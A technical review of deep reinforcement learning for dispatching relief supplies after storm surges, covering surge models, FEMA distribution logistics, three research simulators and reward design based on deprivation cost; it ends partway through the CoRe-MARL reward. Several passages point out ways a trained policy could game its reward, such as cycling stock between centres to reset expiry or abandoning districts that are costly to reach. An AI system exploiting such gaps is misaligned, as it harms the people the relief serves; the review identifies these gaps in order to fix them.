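# Deep reinforcement learning for relief distribution in storm surges: reliability, safety constraints and field conditions

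## Storm surges, relief supplies and the case for learned decisions

Relief distribution means getting water, food and medicine to people after a disaster has closed shops and broken supply lines. After a storm surge, a flood that a storm drives in from the sea, dispatchers must decide every few hours which supplies go where, over roads that may be under water. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make such a series of decisions by trial and error in a simulated emergency. Researchers have tried it for relief distribution since at least 2021. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from computer experiments, some of which replay real storms.

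### Flooding from the sea

The National Hurricane Center's *Storm Surge Overview* defines a storm surge as an abnormal rise in water level, above the predicted tide, produced by a storm. Surge and tide together make the storm tide, which can reach 20 feet (about 6 metres), excluding waves. Surge is caused mainly by wind. In deep water, the circulation that a hurricane creates in the sea can turn downward, so no surge appears at the surface. In shallow water near the coast, the sea floor blocks the downward flow, and the water rises and moves inland. It also runs up rivers and canals, well away from the beach. The surge from Hurricane Ian killed 41 people in 2022.

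Dispatchers have to plan relief deliveries around uncertain surge forecasts. The height of a surge depends on the storm's strength, size, forward speed and angle of approach, and small changes in any of them matter. A faster storm raises the water higher at the shoreline, while a slower one pushes it farther inland. The US National Weather Service generally issues a surge watch within 48 hours of the event and a warning within 36, according to CBS News' *What is "storm surge?"*. *A Review of Application of Machine Learning in Storm Surge Problems* (2023) puts the average position error of typhoon track forecasts near 100 km and adds that the most detailed surge models take too much computing for real-time use. One surge may flood more than 100 km of coast, according to PreventionWeb's *Storm surge*. An ordinary track error can therefore move much of the flood to different districts, so dispatchers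 have a day or two to load trucks without yet knowing which districts will need the supplies.

A flood on a large river is usually easier to plan for than a storm surge. Its crest moves downstream past one town after another, upstream gauges register it first, and a dry town can often supply a flooded one. A surge can flood the roads of several neighbouring districts within the same few hours, so they cannot borrow supplies from each other. Waves and currents erode coastal highways, so some of those roads may be gone when the water drops. The Hurricane Center counts the spread of a surge's salt water into estuaries and bayous as a danger to public health, and the salt water can also spoil shallow wells, which adds to the demand for bottled water.

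### The route of a pallet of water

FEMA's *Distribution Management Plan Guide 2.0* (2022), the federal emergency agency's manual for states and localities, describes how supplies such as bottled water reach households in the United States. The water starts at a federal base or staging area, a temporary yard where trucks unload and reload. Someone must first decide how much to send. FEMA's default is three litres of water and two meals per person per day, and the need over 72 or 96 hours determines the scale of the operation. A district of 20,000 people needs 180,000 litres for three days. That fills ten tractor-trailers at 18,000 litres each, the figure given in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Commodities*. The Corps lists trailers and drivers among the things that run short. Ordering extra to be safe is also risky, because FEMA warns that sending too much into a disaster area can hamper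 the response.

The pallet then reaches the state's staging area, ideally located within about an hour of the damaged area, and a dispatcher decides where it goes next. It usually goes to a distribution point, such as a school or sports ground, where residents collect supplies. The smallest standard site described in *POD transcript*, a FEMA training script, has one lane of cars and 19 staff, and serves 5,000 people a day. At the default ration, that site hands out 15,000 litres a day, which is most of a trailer-load. The next size up serves 10,000 people a day with 34 staff. Sending a second trailer to a site without the staff to unload it doesn't help, and another site may be running out of supplies.

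The choice of vehicle depends on the condition of the route. A tractor-trailer carries the most, but a flooded street may require a high-water truck, a boat or a small box truck, and workers then split the load at the staging area. In Nepal, cargo drones have carried food to communities cut off by floods, according to the World Food Programme's *Nepal floods*.

The dispatcher also has to choose a road. FEMA asks states to establish alternative routes ahead of time, because debris or a low bridge can stop a truck on the main one. Distribution points generally open in daylight and restock after closing, so a truck that turns back at two in the morning can leave a site with nothing to hand out the next day. Residents take the water home from the site by car or on foot. People in nursing homes or remote houses who cannot travel need delivery to the door, so the dispatcher has to choose a vehicle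 and a road again for them.

### Reinforcement learning with one truck

Each of these decisions affects the options for the next, since a truck on one road is not available for another. Reinforcement learning deals with this kind of sequential problem. Suppose one truck serves two districts, Hill with 6,000 people and Harbour with 4,000. The truck can make one trip in the morning and one in the afternoon, and a single load supplies either district for the day. Both roads are open in the morning, but there is an 80% chance that the tide will flood the low-lying road to Harbour by the afternoon.

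The *state* is the full situation at a given moment: the water level, the condition of both roads, the stocks in each district and the position of the truck. The *observation* is the part of the state that the decision-maker can see, which may be only a road report from three hours ago. An *action* is a decision, here Hill or Harbour. After each action the simulator returns a number, the *reward*, which here is 1 for every thousand people supplied. An *episode* is one simulated emergency, in this case two trips. A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It can be written by hand, as in "Serve the larger district first".

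The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that the policy will collect, on average, from that state to the end of the episode:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \mid s \,\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s is the state, and each r is the reward after one of the T remaining decisions. (Many studies also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1.) Going to Hill first gives a reward of 6 immediately and another 4 with probability 0.2, so the expected total for the morning is 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8. Going to Harbour first is better even though its immediate reward is only 4, because the road to Hill stays open and the total is 4 + 6 = 10.

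A learning program can discover this without being given the 80% figure. It runs the same day thousands of times and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher totals. Harbour first gives a total of 10 every time, while Hill first gives 6 in about four runs out of five.

With two districts, the program could keep a table with one row for each situation, but the table soon becomes too large as districts are added. Ten districts with five possible stock levels each, joined by ten roads that are either open or closed, give ten billion situations. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes in the observation as a list of numbers and outputs a decision. Similar situations tend to produce similar outputs, so the network can respond to a flood that never came up in training, though the response is not guaranteed to be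 good.

Research systems have the same parts on a larger scale. In *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026), each relief centre makes its own decisions. Every day, a centre divides its stock between local residents, a reserve and each of the other centres. Its observation covers its own records and limited information about the rest of the network. All the centres share one reward, so a centre gains nothing by hoarding supplies while another goes short.

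### Learned policies and re-solved plans

The established way to plan relief is mathematical optimisation, in which planners write down the trucks, stocks, roads and needs as equations and a solver searches for the best plan. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2019 to 2024, reports that such models give optimal or near-optimal answers where the goal and the limits are clear. Large problems are harder to solve. A truck can visit ten stops in 3.6 million different orders, and fifteen stops in 1.3 trillion. Solvers rule out most of these without examining them, but the time needed to find an exact answer still tends to rise steeply as vehicles and districts are added. To keep the problem solvable, modellers often reduce the uncertainty to a few scenarios and make strong assumptions about how people will behave.

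Aid groups can gain time by placing supplies early, as Direct Relief did in October 2026 when it put medical supplies at 14 health facilities on the US Gulf Coast ahead of a storm (Burkholz, 2026, *Gulf Coast Hurricane Threat*). But they cannot know in advance which roads will be passable after landfall, so any delivery plan made before the storm will need changing.

A trained network avoids the wait because most of the computation is done in training, long before the storm. During the emergency, it needs only one pass over the current observation to produce a decision. *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (2026), which concerns repair crews for a damaged power grid, reports that such methods replan in milliseconds to seconds but give up exact optimality for speed. The closest case to a surge dispatcher is a 2023 study by Wang, Chen and Wang, based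 on the surge from Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. Pu and colleagues report that that study's policy came close to the optimal plan in drastically less computing time. This is encouraging, but it is a case study of a single surge.

Many optimisation models assume one planner who knows the whole network. Chowdhury and colleagues object that relief centres in an emergency work from delayed and aggregated reports of one another's stocks, and a learned policy can at least be trained with the same limited information.

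A plan fixed the day before is a weak baseline, though, because planners can re-solve their model whenever news arrives, over a window that moves forward with time (a rolling horizon). Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*, cite recent rolling-horizon work on real operational data and present their own method, using Typhoon Noru (2022) as the case. Their model first chooses storage sites for the most likely storm track. It then keeps those stocks in place and re-solves the deliveries for five possible landfalls, treating any stock inside the impact zone as lost. For each landfall, it calculates the time to finish all deliveries and the share of demand left unmet. Planners can weight these results by the forecast's probabilities, and repeat the exercise as the storm approaches, to decide when to dispatch. Dispatching early allows more time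 on the road but carries a greater risk of stocking the wrong place, since the forecast improves as the storm approaches. For local deliveries, a separate routine finds the roads that carry too much of the plan, raises the penalty for using them and solves again to spread out the routes. Planners can inspect every layer of this method and account for a newly closed road by changing an input.

In the two-district example, re-solving can fail if the solver assumes that roads open in the morning will stay open all day. Both orders of visit then score 10, so the solver may pick Hill first, and re-solving in the afternoon comes too late for Harbour. A solver that accounts for the 80% chance of flooding computes an expected score of 10 for visiting Harbour first and 6.8 for visiting Hill first, so it sends the truck to Harbour, as the trained policy does. Both methods can therefore plan for flooding,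 but the trained policy needs little computation at the time of each decision. That advantage matters only when a solver cannot work through enough possible futures between decisions. A modern solver may be fast enough for a handful of trucks and a decision every hour. The case for a trained network is much stronger with hundreds of vehicles and road reports arriving by the minute.

The network also brings problems. Pu and colleagues list the supply of good training data, the difficulty of interpreting what a model has learned, and doubt about whether a solution for one disaster will work in another. A fair test would compare a learned policy with an optimiser that re-solves the problem over several possible futures, giving both the same information and time limit.

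### Use in real emergencies

A brief search of the web and news coverage found no relief agency that has let a reinforcement learning policy direct supplies in a real emergency, though such a search can miss a local or unpublicised pilot. Pu and colleagues describe four studies of machine learning for relief distribution, all using reinforcement learning, and likewise report no field use for any of them.

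Agencies use other AI tools, mostly for planning. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses a tool called SCOUT to help planners choose suppliers, warehouses and delivery routes for food. The agency has deployed it in several regions of Africa, according to its *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance*. The WFP Innovation Accelerator credits SCOUT with cutting emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day. That is a large gain, but this planning still works on a much longer timescale than the hourly dispatch of trucks. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that UN agencies are also testing AI to reach dangerous areas and speed up disaster response.

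Robert van Steenbergen and colleagues at the University of Twente came closer to the dispatcher's job by building algorithms that choose the vehicle, the order of stops and how to divide scarce supplies, and that revise the plan as information comes in. They tested the algorithms on simulations of six past disasters, including Hurricane Dorian in the Bahamas. Adding drones to the fleet cut transport costs by 7 to 16% and increased the number of reachable locations by 11 to 56%, but these figures do not show how much the learned decisions contributed. The tests involved no real convoys.

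## What the training simulator contains

A policy can learn only from events its simulator can produce. In surge relief, the storm's track determines the water level along the coast, the water floods the ground and blocks roads, and blocked roads delay shipments. The storm also changes how much people need and how much arrives from outside. Recent simulators tend to model one part of this chain in detail. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective storm surge risk assessment and deep reinforcement learning based evacuation planning*, modelled flooding in detail for Daya Bay in southern China, but their policy plans evacuations rather than supply deliveries. CoRe-MARL, the relief-centre system built by Chowdhury and colleagues, distributes supplies but does not simulate flooding.

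### The storm and the sea

A surge model starts from a short description of the storm. SLOSH, the model that the US National Weather Service uses, takes the storm's track, pressure, size and forward speed and builds a wind field from them, according to the National Hurricane Center. It then calculates how the wind and pressure move the water. Surge models of this kind, called hydrodynamic models, rest on the shallow-water equations, which treat the sea as one layer that moves at its average speed from surface to bottom. One of the equations keeps account of the volume of water:

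$$\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial [u(H+\zeta)]}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial [v(H+\zeta)]}{\partial y} = 0$$

Here H is the mean depth, ζ is the height of the surface above its mean, and u and v are the water's speeds in the two horizontal directions. Where more water flows in than out, the surface rises. *A Review of Application of Machine Learning in Storm Surge Problems* sets out two further equations, which give the acceleration of the water from wind, air pressure, the slope of the surface, the Earth's rotation and friction. The wind term is divided by the depth, so the same wind accelerates shallow water more than deep water.

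ADCIRC, a model popular with coastal researchers, solves these equations on a mesh of triangles that are small near the coast and large in the open ocean. *Multivariate Gaussian process emulation for multifidelity computer models with high-dimensional spatial outputs* (2026) says ADCIRC is more accurate when combined with SWAN, a wave model. The computing time for a run depends on the mesh. *LASSE* (2025) reports 8.8 seconds per storm on 40 processor cores for a Bay of Bengal mesh with 62,009 points, about 1 km apart at the coast. That spacing is too coarse to show which streets are dry. *Storm Surge in Color* (2025) describes a mesh of the Texas coast with 3.35 million points, tens of metres apart near the shore. *Global Location-Invariant Peak Storm Surge Prediction* (2026) uses a global mesh of 12.8 million points, which required too much computing to run every storm in its set.

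SLOSH is designed to run quickly. It can represent levees, gaps in barriers and water running over roads, but it leaves out waves on top of the surge, normal river flow and flooding from rain. Taylor and Liu (2020), in *Latest Developments in the NWS' Sea Lake and Overland Surges from Hurricanes*, timed a simulation of Hurricane Katrina at 58.8 minutes on one processor and about 13 minutes on eight. They also cite a finding that SLOSH's surge heights are within about 20% of high-water marks when the model is run with the best after-the-event estimates of the storm. Using a forecast storm adds much larger errors, so the Weather Service runs SLOSH on about 630 variations of each forecast. NOAA's *P-Surge* system bases these variations on forecasters' average errors over the previous five years. A training simulator could generate its storms in the same way.

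Trucks do not affect the sea, so the simulator can replay floods that a hydrodynamic model computed in advance. CoRe-MARL trains for 30,000 episodes but reuses the same 160 training scenarios throughout. At 58.8 minutes per run on one processor, SLOSH would take about six and a half days to compute 160 floods, compared with more than three years to compute a new one for every episode. The water model's run time therefore limits how many different storms the policy can train on, but has little effect on how long it can train.

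Training a second neural network to imitate the hydrodynamic model, as *PACT* (2026) does for ADCIRC, makes it possible to simulate more storms with less computation. In *Reduced-Order Surrogates for Forced Flexible Mesh Coastal-Ocean Models* (2026), networks imitating a different coastal model ran in 4 to 12 seconds on a laptop, with typical errors of roughly 6 to 18 cm against measured water levels. If a road closes at 30 cm of water, an 18 cm error can make the simulator treat it as open when it would be closed, or the reverse.

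*GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (Sano, Casagrande and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Lido di Venezia, the barrier island off Venice, by replaying hourly tide-gauge readings from 1983 to 2024 instead of using a surge model. The policy chooses emergency actions such as placing sandbags, opening shelters and evacuating residents. Using real water levels is a considerable advantage, but the record includes only storms that happened, and a single gauge represents the whole island. The forecasts are artificial. They are perfect in one experiment, and in another the simulator adds an error that grows from 2 cm at one hour ahead to 6 cm at twelve hours.

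### From water level to flooded ground

The Lido simulator turns the gauge reading into flood depth with the "bathtub" rule, which assumes that the water lies flat across the land:

$$d = \max(0,\; \eta - z - b)$$

The depth d at a location is the water level η minus the ground height z and the height b of any local protection. If the water stands at 1.6 m and the ground at 1.1 m, the depth is 50 cm. Sandbags add 40 cm of protection and reduce the depth to 10 cm. The simulator counts residents as exposed at depths of 20 cm or more, so one sandbag deployment removes everyone in the zone from the exposed count.

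The rule takes very little computation, but both heights must be measured from the same zero. In Zhoushan, on the Chinese coast, the zero of the tide tables lies 2.26 m below mean sea level, according to *Dynamic Inundation Simulation in Complex Coastal Zones* (2026). A programmer who overlooks that difference sets the simulated water level about two metres too high.

Even when heights are measured from the right zero, the bathtub rule ignores how water reaches a place and how long it takes. It floods low ground behind an intact wall, and it spreads the flood inland instantly, although a real tide may turn before the water gets there. Sanders, Wing and Bates, in *Flooding is Not Like Filling a Bath* (2024), cite studies in which the rule doubled flood depths or overstated the flooded area by more than 200%. They also collected comparisons with observed floods, scored from 0 (no overlap between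 the simulated and observed flood) to 1 (a perfect match). In six coastal comparisons, the bathtub rule scored between 0.11 and 0.52 and physics-based models between 0.47 and 0.91. The physics-based model scored higher in all but one, a 2012 flood in the United States, where it scored 0.47 and the bathtub rule 0.52.

The errors can be much smaller, and they can go in either direction. *Modeling the Combined Impact of Rainfall and Storm Tide on Coastal Cities* (2021) compared the bathtub rule with a model of Norfolk, Virginia, that included rain and storm drains, under 2020 sea levels. The bathtub rule overstated flooding near the shore by 9.5%, while the fuller model showed 9% more flooding inland, caused by rain and backed-up pipes. A dispatch policy trained on the bathtub version would learn to avoid some usable roads near the shore and to use some flooded ones inland.

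A compromise is to let water spread only between neighbouring map cells that connect to the sea. This keeps water out of isolated hollows, provided the map includes the walls. *Dynamic Inundation Simulation in Complex Coastal Zones* gives the example of a seawall 4 m high and 5 m wide. Averaging it into a map cell 30 m across lowers its height on the map to less than 3 m, so a simulated surge of 3.5 m flows over it, although the real wall would hold the surge back. Writing the wall's true height back into the map corrects this. A full hydrodynamic run on a 10 m grid represents the flow better but can take hours or days.

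### Flooded roads at Daya Bay and on the Lido

For Daya Bay, Liu and colleagues used ADCIRC with SWAN and invented five typhoons. All five follow the track of Typhoon Mangkhut (2018), with central pressures from 910 to 950 hPa and maximum winds from 57 down to 41 metres per second. The mesh has 38,407 points, about 100 to 150 m apart near the local coast. For each typhoon, the researchers took the greatest extent of the flood, sorted the depths into five hazard levels and combined these with three classes of road to get a risk level. In training, the policy pays a penalty for each risky map cell that it enters:

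| Water depth | Primary road | Secondary road | Tertiary road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–50 cm | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| 50–120 cm | −8 | −8 | −16 |
| 120–300 cm | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| Over 300 cm | −16 | −32 | −32 |

The policy guides one evacuee across a grid of cells 16 m wide, about 19,000 of which are part of the problem. Its inputs are the roads, shelters, risks and distances within 160 m, and it scores the eight possible directions. The policy gains 100 points for reaching a shelter and loses 1 for each step. It gains 2 points for moving closer to a shelter and loses 1 for moving away. To speed up training, Liu and colleagues removed moves that leave the road or double back, which cut the eight directions to about three. They also confined the search to a corridor around a rough path.

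They trained the policy on the 920, 930 and 940 hPa typhoons and tested it on the strongest, at 910 hPa. They left out the weakest typhoon because it barely reached the inland roads. From 1,000 random starting points, the policy found the optimal route 668 times, and its other routes overlapped with the optimal one by 88% on average. This is a good result in simulation for a storm stronger than any in training, but the test is narrow because the storm follows the same track over the same roads and the water stands still throughout each episode.

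A relief simulator could reuse the flood maps, but it would need different rules for the roads. The hazard levels come from a curve of damage to transport facilities, which is a poor guide to whether anyone can get through. Under the penalties above, a highway under two metres of water adds 8 points per cell, the same as the basic penalty for walking eight cells, or about 130 m. Because no depth closes a road completely, an agent trained with these penalties to drive a truck would learn to attempt roads where the truck would be lost.

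In the Lido simulator, a road junction becomes impassable at a modelled depth of 30 cm. This restricts actions such as assisted evacuation, which requires a passable path from the zone to a shelter. A firm limit suits trucks better, but it makes small errors in depth matter. If the model gives 32 cm and the true depth is 28 cm, the policy loses a usable road. The limit is also the same for every vehicle, whereas a relief dispatcher may have high-water trucks that can use roads closed to a van. A simulator for relief would need a separate limit for each type of vehicle.

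### Delays, needs and deliveries in CoRe-MARL

CoRe-MARL uses a single number, the disruption h, in place of a model of the storm, the water and the roads. h ranges from 0 to 1. Each episode lasts 20 days and involves six relief centres. The disruption begins between day 2 and day 6 and follows one of five courses, which the simulator never reveals to the policy. In the formulas below, s is the number of days since the onset, and p is the elapsed fraction of the time between the onset and the end of the episode.

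| Hidden course | Disruption h | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Early recovery | $e^{-s/7}$ | Starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after a week |
| Delayed peak | $p/0.55$ until $p = 0.55$, then $e^{-(p-0.55)/0.28}$ | Climbs to 1 just after the midpoint, then falls |
| Progressive worsening | $0.15 + 0.85\,p^{1.4}$ | Climbs from 0.15 to 1 |
| Persistent disruption | $0.72 + 0.08\sin(2\pi p)$ | Stays between 0.64 and 0.80 |
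| Aftershock | The larger of $e^{-s/5}$ and $0.9\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}((p-0.72)/0.12)^2}$ | Falls, then peaks again at 0.9 |

The simulator also gives each centre a role at random, so that every episode has two shortage centres, two surplus centres and two balanced ones. The role determines how strongly the disruption affects a centre. Leaving out small random fluctuations, the demand D and the incoming supply S at centre i on day t are:

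$$D_{it} = \bar D_i\, r^D_i\,(1 + z\beta_i h_t)$$

$$S_{it} = \tilde S_{it}\, r^S_i\,\max\{0,\; 1 - z\delta_i h_t + z\eta_i g_t\}$$

Here $\bar D_i$ and $\tilde S_{it}$ are ordinary demand and supply, z is the episode's severity (0.8 to 1.2), and the other symbols with subscript i depend on the centre's role. The term g is outside relief, which is zero for the first two to six days after onset, peaks about a week after it starts, and then fades.

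One of the six centres has an ordinary demand of 27,091 pounds a day and an ordinary supply of 19,775 pounds. If it is assigned the shortage role with mid-range values (r^D = 1.1, β = 0.6, r^S = 0.9, δ = 0.5), its demand rises to about 47,700 pounds and its supply drops to about 8,900 on the worst day of an average episode, before outside relief arrives, when h and z are both 1. That day's deliveries meet less than a fifth of its demand. Surplus centres lose little supply and later receive a larger boost from outside relief, so the simulator creates the imbalance that transfers between centres are meant to correct.

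Transfers depend on the disruption of the link between two centres, which is the larger of the values at its two ends. (The printed formula repeats the same centre's value, evidently a misprint.) At each end, the value is z times h times the centre's vulnerability, with a ceiling of 0.95. If the shortage centre has a vulnerability of 0.5 and the other end is less disrupted, the link disruption is 0.5. Travel time is then

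$$\tau = 1 + \text{Binomial}(3,\, 0.5)\ \text{days}$$

A shipment takes one day, plus another day for each head in three coin tosses. The probability is 1/8 for one day, 3/8 for two days, 3/8 for three days and 1/8 for four days, and the average is 2.5 days. The loss in transit is uniform between 0 and 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so between 900 and 1,000 of every 1,000 pounds sent arrive, with an average of 950. The receiving centre learns the delay and the loss only on delivery.

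Under the same formulas, every shipment arrives within four days and loses at most 19% of its load, even on the worst link. The simulator therefore can't represent a washed-out bridge that cuts off a town for a week, and training doesn't reward the policy for building up stock for one. Unmet demand also doesn't carry over to the next day, so people who receive nothing on Monday don't need more on Tuesday.

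A policy could also keep supplies from expiring in the simulator by sending them back and forth between centres. Supplies expire after seven days in storage, and centres ship their oldest stock first, but every shipment counts as new when it arrives. Recording the age of each shipment would prevent this.

For a case study of Hurricane Ian, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the hidden courses with the daily share of customers without electricity in six Florida counties. They scaled the effect on each county by its number of applications for federal assistance per 1,000 electricity customers. This makes the timing of the disruption realistic, but the link between power cuts and relief demand is still an assumption.

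### Measured and assumed quantities

None of the three simulators contains records of real relief deliveries. The Lido simulator is the easiest to check because Sano and colleagues published their code. Liu and colleagues could not release their water-level, elevation and road data under Chinese security rules.

| Simulator | Measured | Assumed or computed |
|---|---|---|
| Daya Bay (Liu and colleagues) | Track of Typhoon Mangkhut; ground and barrier heights; road network; water levels at two tide stations in three 2023 typhoons, used to check the model | Five storm strengths; winds; flood depths on land, without drainage or seepage into the soil; road risk levels and penalties |
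| Lido di Venezia (Sano and colleagues) | Hourly water levels at one gauge, 1983–2024; ground heights; roads and buildings; 2021 census | Flat water surface; no effect from MOSE, Venice's flood barrier; forecast errors; limits of 20 cm for exposure and 30 cm for roads; effect of sandbags |
| CoRe-MARL, synthetic disruptions (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Daily receipts of a six-branch food bank, 2018–2021, used as ordinary supply | Ordinary demand (12% of residents, 3.6 pounds each per day); the five courses; changes in demand and supply; all travel times and losses |
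| CoRe-MARL, Hurricane Ian (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Power cuts and assistance applications by county; one real distribution point per county | Effect of power cuts on demand, supply and transport; ordinary supply, borrowed from the food bank; all travel times and losses |

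## What the policy is told to achieve

Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most reward. After a surge there is rarely enough transport to reach every district at once, so the reward formula determines which district gets the first truck. The designers write that formula before training starts, and it is the policy's only source of information about the agency's priorities.

### One truck and three districts

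Suppose one loaded truck can supply any one of three districts and cannot make another trip for 12 hours. Quay is 5 km away and has 2,000 residents, who last received water 12 hours ago. Market is 20 km away, and its 5,000 residents have waited 24 hours. Cape is 40 km away, and its 1,500 residents have waited 60 hours. The table gives the figures that determine the choice under each objective.

| Objective | Quay | Market | Cape | First delivery |
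|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest delivery cost (km to drive) | 5 | 20 | 40 | Quay |
| Fewest late districts (new waits over 30 hours if skipped) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Market |
| Least unmet demand (people without water if skipped) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 | Market |
| Lowest deprivation cost (cost added if skipped) | 5,200 | 28,100 | 87,600 | Cape |
| Equality (hours since the last delivery) | 12 | 24 | 60 | Cape |

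Delivery cost cannot be the whole objective, because the cheapest plan is to deliver nothing. Adding a fixed penalty for lateness is not enough, because the penalty doesn't grow with the wait. Cape has waited longest, but it is already late, so going there avoids no penalty. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016), in *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, add that if the penalty is low, a model will skip the places that are expensive to reach, because the penalty is less than the cost of delivery.

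They also object to counting unmet demand, because two places with the same shortage get the same priority even if one has gone without for much longer. Many such models also add each day's shortage to the next, although someone who has gone three days without food can't eat three days' worth when the truck arrives.

### Deprivation cost

The fourth row of the table uses deprivation cost, a figure for the suffering caused by going without a supply. The idea comes from Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013), in *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*. They define it as the "economic valuation of the human suffering" that results from lack of access to a good or service, and they propose that planners minimise the sum of logistics cost and deprivation cost. The cost per person usually takes an exponential form:

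$$\gamma(\delta) = e^{a}\left(e^{b\delta} - 1\right)$$

Here δ is the time since the person last had the supply, a sets the general level of the cost, and b sets how fast it climbs. van Steenbergen, van Heeswijk and Mes (2023), in *The Stochastic Dynamic Post-Disaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs*, set a to 0 and b to 0.065. If δ is in hours, the cost is 3.8 after one day, 21.6 after two and 106.8 after three. The cost is convex, meaning that it climbs faster the longer the person goes without the supply.

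Cape comes before Market because the cost is convex in waiting time. Another 12 hours without water raises the cost per resident in Market from 3.8 to 9.4, which adds about 28,100 across 5,000 people. In Cape, it raises the cost per resident from 48.4 to 106.8, which adds about 87,600 across only 1,500 people. If every hour of waiting added the same cost per resident, Market would come first because more people live there.

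Lowering b from 0.065 to 0.03 flattens the curve enough to send the truck to Market. Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues, in *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions*, estimated such a curve for drinking water by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay, and found that the cost does not rise in proportion to the waiting time. Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, in *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations*, used the choices people make between options. These studies give the curve some empirical basis, but survey answers are weak evidence about a third day without water. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a naive estimate could assign a higher deprivation cost to the same thirst in richer people. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras avoid this by using one curve for everyone, arguing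 that relief groups rarely have detailed data about individuals after a disaster.

Their model adds the deprivation cost when a delivery arrives and then resets it to zero. A separate term adds the cost for everyone still waiting at the end of the planning period. Without that term, a district that no truck ever visited would add nothing to a plan's total, and a policy trained on the resulting reward could learn to abandon the districts with the longest waits.

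The reset assumes that delivering water undoes all the harm of going without it. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras acknowledge that some harm is permanent but leave it out because it makes the calculation harder. Their model also forbids deliveries to a place that has gone without a critical supply for longer than a person can survive, because it assumes the people there have died. This rule would be dangerous in a dispatch system, because a neighbour or a church group may have brought water that was never recorded, and the system would then send nothing to people who were still alive.

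### Efficiency, effectiveness and equity

A convex cost protects people with long waits, but the plan with the lowest total can still distribute suffering very unevenly. Chowdhury and colleagues cite Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), who concluded that total deprivation cost alone does not adequately account for inequality and proposed correcting it with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone bears the same cost, towards 1, when one party bears all of it. *Dynamics of Deprivation Cost in Last Mile Distribution (2014)* takes a stricter approach and minimises the largest deprivation cost, so reducing other costs does not improve a plan's score unless the largest one also falls.

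Studies of reinforcement learning often name three aims. Efficiency means a low delivery cost, effectiveness means less suffering, and equity means a fair division between districts. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning approach for resource allocation in humanitarian logistics*, represent each aim by its own cost. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *DHL*, train a neural network on a similar trade-off between economic cost and suffering. Milani, Arnold and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding Reinforcement Learning Modeling Capabilities in Emergency Supply Distribution via Action Masking*, give the *DHL* objective as a weighted sum to minimise:

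$$\xi_1 \sum_{i,t} c_i\, a_{it} \;+\; \xi_2 \sum_{i,t} \Gamma(S_{it}) \;+\; \xi_3 \sum_i \Gamma(S_{i,T+1})$$

The first term is the access cost, where c is the cost of sending one unit to district i and a is the number of units sent in period t (in the deprivation formula, a is not an amount). S is the district's unmet need, and Γ is the deprivation cost of leaving that need unmet for one more period. The ξ's are the weights. The last term is called the "unfairness cost", but it adds up the deprivation cost that remains after the final period T and does not compare districts with one another.

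The sum still favors an even division because Γ is convex. With the curve Milani and colleagues use in their experiments, two districts each two units short cost about 2,800 together, while one district four units short costs about 28,200, ten times as much for the same total shortage.

Those experiments also show how a constant in the code can make a remote place wait. Leaving a location one unit short for one period costs about 313. A trip costs 200 plus 50 for each step along the list of locations, so some trips cost 350 or more. For that period alone, leaving those locations one unit short costs less than making the trip. Once the shortage reaches two units, its cost jumps to about 1,400, which is more than the cost of the trip. Milani and colleagues chose these numbers for a test problem with three to five locations, not as a policy on remote villages, but the same kind of constant would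 have that effect in a working system.

van Steenbergen and colleagues simply add transport cost and deprivation cost, with no separate weights and no equity term. This looks more neutral than it is, since the curve itself fixes how much driving an hour of thirst is worth. In one test with three districts, their cheapest learned plan covered 81% of demand, while a simple rule covered 96%. A plan can therefore do well on the combined cost and leave nearly a fifth of demand unmet. The journal version, *The Stochastic Dynamic Postdisaster Inventory Allocation Problem with Trucks and UAVs* (2025), reports that drones lowered the two costs together by 16–20% and the longest waits by 19–40%, at similar coverage. The longest wait fell although the objective contains no equity term, which is what one would hope for from a convex cost.

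Ahmad, Tayyab and Habib (2025), in *An enhanced deep reinforcement learning approach*, pursue all three aims over the first 72 hours after a disaster. They tested their method on 30 hypothetical problems and an earthquake case, and for most problems it came within 10% of the optimum on average. The optimum is the best possible score under the modellers' objective, so a policy can come close to it and still send water to the wrong district if that objective is wrong.

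Modellers usually choose the weights. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras argue that, without a common scale for money and welfare, subjective parameters tilt the result towards the modellers' own preferences. Deprivation cost supplies a common scale, but someone still has to choose the curve. The agency that answers to both Cape and Market should decide how long Cape may wait so that Market can drink, and it can only do so if the modellers present the weights in terms of litres and hours.

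### The CoRe-MARL reward worked by hand

CoRe-MARL leaves out waiting time and transport cost altogether. Its reward uses the service ratio, the share of a centre's demand that the centre meets in a day:

$$R = 2\,q_{\min} - 3E - 4\max(0,\; 0.6 - Q)$$

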